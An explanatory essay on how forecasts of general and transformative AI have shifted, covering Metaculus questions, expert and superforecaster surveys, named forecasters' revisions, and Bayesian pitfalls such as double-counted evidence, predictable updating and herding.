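Metaculus has two long-running questions about general AI. The easier one, which Anthony (2020) opened in January of that year, concerns "weakly general" AI. To qualify, a single system must pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot award, and score 90% on a test of working out what pronouns refer to. It must also match the 75th percentile of students on the SAT mathematics section and learn to explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play.

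The harder question opened on 23 August 2020. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a play-money market, uses the same criteria. One system must be able to:

- pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges exchange text, images and audio with it and try to expose it as a machine;
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, when given suitable robot hardware and written instructions;
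- answer at least 75% of the questions in every MMLU subject and 90% on average;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a coding benchmark, with its first answer.

Progress in language models is directly relevant to three of these. Someone who expects AI to automate research in 2028 but robots to remain clumsy until 2035 should answer this question with a date in the mid-2030s.

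80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in 2020 the median for the harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), was about 50 years away. By the time 1,499 people had made forecasts, the median was April 2030. It then moved later, to 2031 in December 2024 and June 2033 in late October 2025. The range containing the middle half of the probability also widened, from October 2026–April 2038 to October 2028–June 2045. In mid-March 2026 the median was slightly earlier, at September 2032, according to a copy kept by Longterm Wiki.

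The median forecast moved later by at least 18 months over ten months in 2025. The passage of time alone should have delayed it by ten months at most.

A forecast can depend heavily on how the question is worded. When 1,554 people had answered Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, the median was December 2026. The criteria require that the system's training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams. A developer who trains on much of the web could hardly show that its model meets that condition, however good the model is at mathematics.

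### What the timing can show

Not every fall in these medians can be treated as a response to the release of a major model. The harder Metaculus question opened three months after OpenAI published the GPT-3 results, so it has no earlier forecast that would show whether GPT-3 changed the median.

ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, between the two surveys whose forecasts differ by 13 years. GPT-4, two widely publicised open letters about AI risk and the first serious government interest in regulation also came between them. Developers already had access to much of ChatGPT's ability, so if its release changed researchers' forecasts, they may have been responding partly to the attention it received. The surveys cannot separate the effects of ability and attention. They show only that the large change came after the summer of 2022, which makes the 2020 scaling results on their own an unlikely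 cause.

The effect of o3 is easier to isolate. As *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* describes, some people predicted the best FrontierMath score for the end of 2025 before OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, and others predicted it afterwards. o3 scored 24%, which was already higher than the first group's median forecast for the end of 2025, and the second group predicted much higher scores than the first. Because the two groups made their forecasts so close together, o3 is the obvious explanation for the difference. But they were forecasting a benchmark on which o3 had just reported a result, and forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive may not have moved as far.

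Researchers can also ask forecasters beforehand how they would react to new developments. For METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), 8 experts and 10 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) predicted how AI progress and its effects on society would change if certain hypothetical developments occurred. If one of those developments occurs, anyone can compare the forecasters' new probabilities with the ones they predicted.

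### Forecasts that came due

In 2021 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned a contest to predict scores on two benchmarks, MMLU and MATH. MATH is a set of problems from school mathematics competitions.

| Benchmark | Best score in 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 7% | 13% | 50% |
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |

The forecasters had not expected about 50% on MATH until 2025.

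Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, also underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters and experts on various risks made individual forecasts and then refined them in teams. The median superforecaster expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the median expert in 2030, but it did so in July 2025. The institute scored the forecasts that September and found that, on four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given an average probability of about 10% to what actually happened, and experts about 25%.

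According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines*, the spread of superforecasters' median forecasts for when advanced AI would arrive shrank by 38% as participants discussed the question during the tournament, while the spread among AI experts grew by 35%. The superforecasters' growing agreement was not a sign of accuracy, since they forecast the benchmarks less accurately than the experts did.

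Although almost everyone underestimated the pace of progress, the evidence about individuals does not favour people with short timelines. The institute found no meaningful relationship between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term risk. The survey of predictions for 2025 likewise favoured neither early nor late HLMI dates. One reason is that people can agree about the next benchmark score and disagree about its consequences. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, who differ greatly over how much automated AI research would follow from better benchmark results, and how much the wider economy would then change.

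### A standing panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, industry figures and superforecasters every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey in the first three rounds.

The institute first reported that experts gave a 23% chance to a "rapid progress" scenario by 2030, but it had actually asked them what share of the panel would later choose that scenario as the best description of events. A forecaster who was certain that 23% of colleagues would choose it, and that they would be wrong, would answer 23% while giving the scenario no chance. The institute corrected its wording after readers objected, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

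The panel has also underestimated AI in the short term. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts expected a score of 14% on one coding benchmark in 2026, but GPT-5.2 reached 33%. When the next round opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, and experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the round had closed, METR published an estimate of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which was already more than four-fifths of the expected increase.

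The experts' longer-range forecasts imply a sharp slowdown. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December 2026 means a doubling about every seven months. At that rate, the horizon would reach eight hours in autumn 2027, but the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert didn't expect this until 2030. Reaching eight hours that late would require each doubling after 2026 to take at least 29 months. The superforecasters' median of 2028 implies a much milder slowdown. The medians for the two questions may come from different people, and some experts may have had good reasons to expect a bottleneck.

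The experts seemed less cautious about AI's effects on society. They forecast its impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale where electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average they gave a 35% chance to the top two levels, which come close to the definition of transformative AI. Their answers about AGI imply only about a 20% chance that most of the panel will agree it exists by 2039. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first is a mean and the second comes from medians, but the experts evidently thought AI could transform society without meeting the panel's demanding definition of AGI.

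Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who had also answered nine months earlier, the expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. These changes are small, given that some well-known individuals moved their forecast dates by years over the same period.

### Following named forecasters

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor* (2026) plots the medians of individuals who have published at least two precise forecasts for roughly the same milestone. That milestone is when AI can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than humans.

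Most of these forecasters moved to earlier dates between 2023 and early 2025. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Wildeford, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the Metaculus community moved to later dates, and only Benjamin Todd moved earlier. Everyone who published a new forecast between January and April 2026 moved earlier. FutureSearch associates this latest shift with rapid progress at Anthropic, which fits the reasons that Wiblin and the AI Futures Project gave for their revisions.

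The unanimity is weaker evidence than it looks. People who saw no reason to change their dates were less likely to publish new ones and be counted. Several of the forecasters also read each other's work, and FutureSearch acknowledges that its definition fits some of them only loosely. It also rounds the dates of the forecasts to four points in time, so a few changes appear in the wrong period.

The tracker's author, who had also moved earlier, felt they could guess the direction of the next update and took this as a reason to update immediately. Conservation of expected evidence requires this for probabilities. Anyone who had done the same in early 2025, after two years of shortening timelines, would have moved the wrong way for the rest of that year.

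The tracker stops in April 2026, so it predates METR's November assessment of Anthropic, as do the latest researcher survey and the panel's spring forecasts. Two weeks later, Croxton (2026) reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. Experts who have just changed their minds are more newsworthy than those who have not, so such reports are weak evidence of how the thousands of researchers in Grace's surveys would answer now.

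## Why a technical finding is hard to turn into a probability

Surveys measure how much forecasts changed but can't establish how much they should have. A forecaster could calculate the right change with Bayes' rule if they knew how probable each finding was under each hypothesis. But there is nowhere to look up those probabilities, and most findings about scaling or generalisation concern something several steps removed from transformative AI.

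### From a laboratory result to an economic effect

A result from small experiments has to hold in the leading systems before it can affect a forecast date. Those systems then have to get better at real work as well as at tests, and that work has to change the economy. Any of these steps can fail. For example, the 2020 advice on model size misled the developers of the largest models. Agents' 80% time horizon rose quickly on METR's tasks but hardly at all in OpenAI's records of its own research.

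An invented example shows how much smaller a finding's effect can be on a forecast of transformative AI than on the technical question it addresses. A forecaster reads that a new training method works in small models, and raises the probability that it will work in leading systems from 50% to 90%. Each later row of the table depends on the row above it.

| Claim | Probability if the row above is true | Probability if it is false | Before the finding | After |
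|---|---|---|---|---|
| The method works in leading systems | – | – | 50% | 90% |
| Leading systems improve greatly by 2030 | 80% | 40% | 60% | 76% |
| AI can do most research work by 2033 | 70% | 20% | 50% | 58% |
| Transformative AI by 2035 | 60% | 10% | 35% | 39% |

A change of 40 points at the top becomes 4 points at the bottom because each step multiplies the change by the gap between its two conditional probabilities (40 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 4). The gap is small when the forecaster doesn't know how much one thing depends on another. If this forecaster had little idea whether better systems would be able to do research, and gave that row 55% and 40% instead of 70% and 20%, the final forecast would rise by only about one point.

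Evidence about a later step in the chain has fewer steps between it and the forecast. If the forecaster had learned something that raised the probability of automated research from 50% to 90%, the forecast for 2035 would have risen from 35% to 55%. METR's November assessment measured the speed of research inside an AI company, so it could reasonably shift forecast dates more than a scaling law did.

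### Four sources of error

A striking finding can fit every hypothesis equally well. In 2018 OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. Gwern later used that rate to estimate that text prediction would reach human level in 2027. A commenter on Joe Carlsmith's essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* remembers other people using it to argue for long timelines. They reasoned that a training run would cost about $1 trillion by 2025 on that trend, so growth would have to stop, and an "AI winter" of disappointment would follow unless AGI came first. Companies could have been spending this fast whether AGI was near or far, so the growth rate alone favoured neither view. The reported rate was also probably wrong, as the commenter puts the true doubling time at 6 to 10 months.

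Forecasters also count related findings as if they were independent. Suppose someone gives a hypothesis a 30% probability, and a new model then sets one record in mathematics and another in coding, each with a likelihood ratio of 2 on its own. If the records are independent evidence, the odds go from 30:70 to 60:70, then to 120:70, or about 63%. If one improvement in training produced both, so that anyone who knew about the mathematics record could have predicted the coding record, the coding record adds nothing and the probability stays at 60/130, or about 46%. Most real cases are somewhere in between, and the forecaster has to estimate how much more likely the coding record is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, given the mathematics record. If that ratio is 1.3, the probability is about 53%.

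A model's margin of error usually leaves out the possibility that the model has the wrong form. The statistical reanalysis of METR's data assumed exponential growth and put the doubling time of the 50% horizon between 3.7 and 5.1 months. At those rates, a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 would reach 2,000 hours between late spring 2028 and spring 2029. If the next doubling takes the central estimate of 4.3 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the date becomes January 2028. If each takes 10% longer, it becomes October 2029. Both dates are outside the original range, even though the data haven't changed.

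Bayes' rule only shifts probability among the hypotheses a forecaster has thought of, so it cannot correct for leaving out the true one. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (Bervoets, Faure and Renou, 2025) shows that other methods of updating can do better than Bayes' rule in this situation.

A finding looks like stronger evidence than it is when readers see only the successes. Suppose 20 groups try a training method that doesn't work, and each has an independent 5% chance of a lucky success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 64%. Suppose also that a method that works would succeed 80% of the time. A reader who sees only the published success, and assumes it was the only experiment, will divide 80% by 5% and use a likelihood ratio of 16. The correct ratio is about 1.6, because at least one of the 20 groups would almost certainly succeed if the method worked, and would still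 have a 64% chance if it didn't.

In 2025, Kokotajlo pushed back his forecast dates. Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, took this as confirmation that AGI would not arrive in 2027 or at any time in Donald Trump's second term. By August 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his dates earlier again, and his median for TED-AI was less than two and a half years away. Anyone who counted the first change as evidence should have counted the second as well. Marcus's older objection, that one detailed scenario is very unlikely to come true exactly as written, doesn't depend on either change.

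### Forecasts that keep moving one way

Carlsmith wrote his essay after noticing a pattern in himself and others. When a stronger model comes out, as everyone expected, people who had not been worried about AI become worried. If they expected the model, their probabilities should already have reflected most of that worry.

His test is to imagine seeing the new model and ask how likely an AI catastrophe would then seem. In his example, somebody is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". They would put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if they saw such a model, and at 10% if GPT-6 turned out otherwise. Their probability today should therefore be 0.80 × 50% + 0.20 × 10%, or 42%. If they say 18%, they probably haven't imagined a scary smart GPT-6 vividly enough, and have assumed it would move them to 20% when it would really move them to 50%.

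Carlsmith failed this test himself. He had published a 5% probability of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% probability that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then. These implied that he would put the risk at about 8% once such systems existed. He expected to be much more frightened than that, and concluded that 5% had been too low.

The test works equally well for timelines. Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI by 2035 a 20% chance, thinks next year's models are 70% likely to stay on trend, and would raise the forecast to 30% if they did. The expected forecast for next year is then at least 0.70 × 30%, or 21%, which is already above 20% even if a break in the trend would send the forecast to zero. If a break would leave it at 15%, today's forecast should be 25.5%.

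A reader of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* asked whether OpenAI's Astra model had influenced the forecasts. The reply was that it had not, because the forecasters already expected increasingly powerful models every few months. Leaving the forecasts unchanged was reasonable if Astra was about as good as they expected.

The test assumes that the later reaction will be wiser than the present one, which Carlsmith accepts is a judgement call. Someone with a phobia of flying shouldn't raise their estimate of the chance of a crash just because they know it will seem more likely once they are on the plane. Carlsmith trusts his future self about AI because he will have seen more of it by then. A forecaster who tends to get carried away by product launches has less reason to trust their future self.

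A forecaster can revise a probability in the same direction several times without making a mistake. Yudkowsky once wrote that to be a slightly better Bayesian is to watch other people update slowly in predictable directions. Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, replied that good forecasters often update this way. If someone gives Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election, the next piece of news is more likely to be good for him than bad. Good news might raise the figure to 63% and bad news might lower it to 54%. If good news is twice as likely as bad, the average stays at 60%, so the forecaster has no reason to raise the figure now, even though a small rise is more likely than a fall.

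A run of revisions in the same direction can also be luck. If each revision is equally likely to go up or down, a forecaster who makes four revisions has a one in eight chance of making them all in the same direction. Among ten such forecasters working independently, the chance that at least one does so is about 74%.

Or the forecaster may be responding correctly to a run of surprises. Suppose someone starts with Cotra's estimate that algorithms improve 1.3-fold a year, gives it the weight of two yearly measurements, and then measures 3.0 every year. Their running average rises to about 1.9 after one year, 2.2 after two and 2.3 after three. Only someone who already knew the true rate could have predicted every step. Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *Learning About the Long Run*, explain the predictable errors of professional economic forecasters in this way. People who update correctly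 can make the same errors when they have to learn slow-moving features of the economy from the data.

Between 2020 and 2022, Cotra raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%, a 2.3-fold increase. Under the rule that a probability should have at most a 1 in *x* chance of growing *x*-fold, she could have given this rise a chance of up to 43% in advance, so its size doesn't suggest an error. But she attributed the rise more to further thinking than to events. If a forecaster expects further thinking to raise the probability of an early date on average, they have a reason to raise it immediately. There is no sign that Cotra expected this in 2020.

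People who had short timelines all along sometimes take it as proof of skill when others move towards their view. Lewis shows why that is unsafe. Suppose the consensus gives 90% to each of ten events, and nine of them happen. Someone who said 99% every time will see the consensus move their way nine times out of ten. Yet their Brier score, which measures squared error, is worse than the consensus score (0.196 against 0.180, where lower is better), because the extra penalty for the one miss outweighs what they gain on the other nine.

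### Herding and deference

Dependent evidence is especially hard to spot when it consists of other people's opinions. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* warned in 2022 that seemingly independent views on timelines may all come from about ten people. *Deference on AI timelines* reported a survey from that October in which 91 forum users named the people they relied on, most often themselves and Cotra. Anyone could take part, so the survey shows little about forecasters in general, but it shows how widely a single report such as Cotra's could spread.

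Suppose ten people announce early dates for transformative AI, and an announcement made independently of the others has a likelihood ratio of 1.2. Ten independent announcements would raise a probability of 30% to 73%. If nine of the ten people are repeating the other one, the probability should rise only to 34%.

Small groups also share inputs in less obvious ways. The AI Futures Project records that in August 2026 Kokotajlo partly deferred to his colleagues Lifland and Greenblatt on the growth of coding speed-up. A private estimate by Greenblatt also influenced his figure for the present speed-up. Both adjustments were sensible, since both colleagues had thought hard about the subject. But a reader who treats Kokotajlo's and Greenblatt's views as independent is counting part of Greenblatt's judgement twice.

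Forecasters can try to avoid "deference cascades" by publishing views they formed without deferring to others. A commenter on *Broad timelines* does roughly this, and adds that allowing for other people's views would make the forecast a bit wider and its median later. Herding may be less of a problem on large platforms. A commenter on *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality* looked for it on Metaculus and found little evidence, although users did like to predict the current median.

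Refusing to defer is also risky, because other people have evidence that one lacks. In April the AI Futures Project discounted the early dates given by company researchers, but METR's November assessment partly supported those researchers. The group's members also have to decide how far to defer to each other. In August a reader pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates were not converging, even though both dates were now not far off. Lifland called this somewhat concerning, and a member of the group said they should discuss it more. Another reader preferred them to keep their differences unless one of them clearly did better on near-term predictions. That is sensible if each explains what the other is missing, since averaging the two dates would hide the reason for the gap.

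### Which remedies improve accuracy

The best evidence for any remedy comes from a tournament on geopolitics rather than AI. Between 2011 and 2015 the Good Judgment Project collected more than 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 questions. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) reports that the most accurate forecasters made frequent, small updates, while the less skilled tended to restate their original forecast or make rare, large changes. Forecasting training, which the organisers assigned experimentally, improved accuracy, and smaller updates accounted for part of the benefit.

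Forecasters who moved in small steps did better mainly because their first forecasts were better and needed less correction, so making small changes wouldn't necessarily make a forecaster accurate. *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* likewise finds weekly changes of one percentage point reasonable but advises against making them on purpose. A large revision like Lifland's in November 2026 looks bad by the tournament's standard, but it is correct if the evidence is strong enough.

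The same research supports scoring near-term predictions. Past accuracy predicted future accuracy, and Atanasov and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which giving more weight to forecasters with good records improved the combined forecast enough to beat prediction markets. However, the questions in that research closed within months. For AI, the scores for 2025 favoured neither early nor late dates. Such scores could in principle favour one or the other, because Epoch AI reports that people who expected HLMI before 2030 tended to predict faster gains on benchmarks.

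Scoring also depends on keeping the questions fixed. When the AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027* in August, its largest miss was on a survey measure of public attention to AI. The forecasters wondered whether they should have chosen a better measure or left the subject out, since public attention doesn't make AI improve faster. Leaving it out would have given earlier dates. Their reason for leaving it out is sound, but forecasters who drop questions only after missing them will make their record look better than it should. A reader replied that the survey deserved more trust than the forecasters' impression that people were talking about AI more, and one of the group agreed.

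Averaging several models helps to the extent that their errors differ. If three models each have a typical error of two years, their average has a typical error of about 1.2 years when the errors are independent, but about 1.9 years when the errors have a correlation of 0.8. The three methods whose agreement made Kokotajlo slightly more confident in August shared a projection of effective compute, and the same people had guessed the inputs to all three. The AI Futures Project conceded that it might have chosen inputs that confirmed its existing views, though it tried not to look at the results first. It has not published a test of whether the weighted mixture predicts better than a single method.

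Forecasters can also widen or shift a model's output to allow for mistakes they haven't found. Halstead's model put the chance of an Automated Coder at 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by 2035, and he lowered these figures to 60% and 80%. Lifland had earlier moved a model's median for a superhuman coder from December 2028 to 2030, and said in August 2026 that the later date looked more accurate. By November, though, his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher, a more advanced milestone, was in 2027. His adjustment seemed justified only while the evidence favoured later dates, so it isn't yet clear that it made the forecast more accurate.

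Publishing a model with its inputs has at least helped others find errors. Outsiders found the faulty curve in the first *AI 2027* model within two months, and a later reviewer used Cotra's published inputs to trace most of her error to algorithmic progress. Nobody could have checked Karnofsky's undocumented conversations in this way. But readers can miss errors even when the inputs are published, and Cotra's figure stood for years before better data showed how wrong it was.

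Forecasters can make Carlsmith's test public by saying in advance what would change their minds, as Greenblatt did in an April statement about a fourfold gain in productivity at Anthropic. This makes it harder to decide later that an unwelcome result was unimportant or that a welcome one was decisive. No study in this field has compared the accuracy of forecasters who do this with that of forecasters who don't.

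Recording the reason for each change to a forecast takes little effort and helps readers judge the evidence behind it. Because the AI Futures Project listed the reasons for its April revision, readers could see that some of the evidence overlapped. The new medians alone would not have shown whether the forecasters had found several pieces of evidence or counted one of them more than once.
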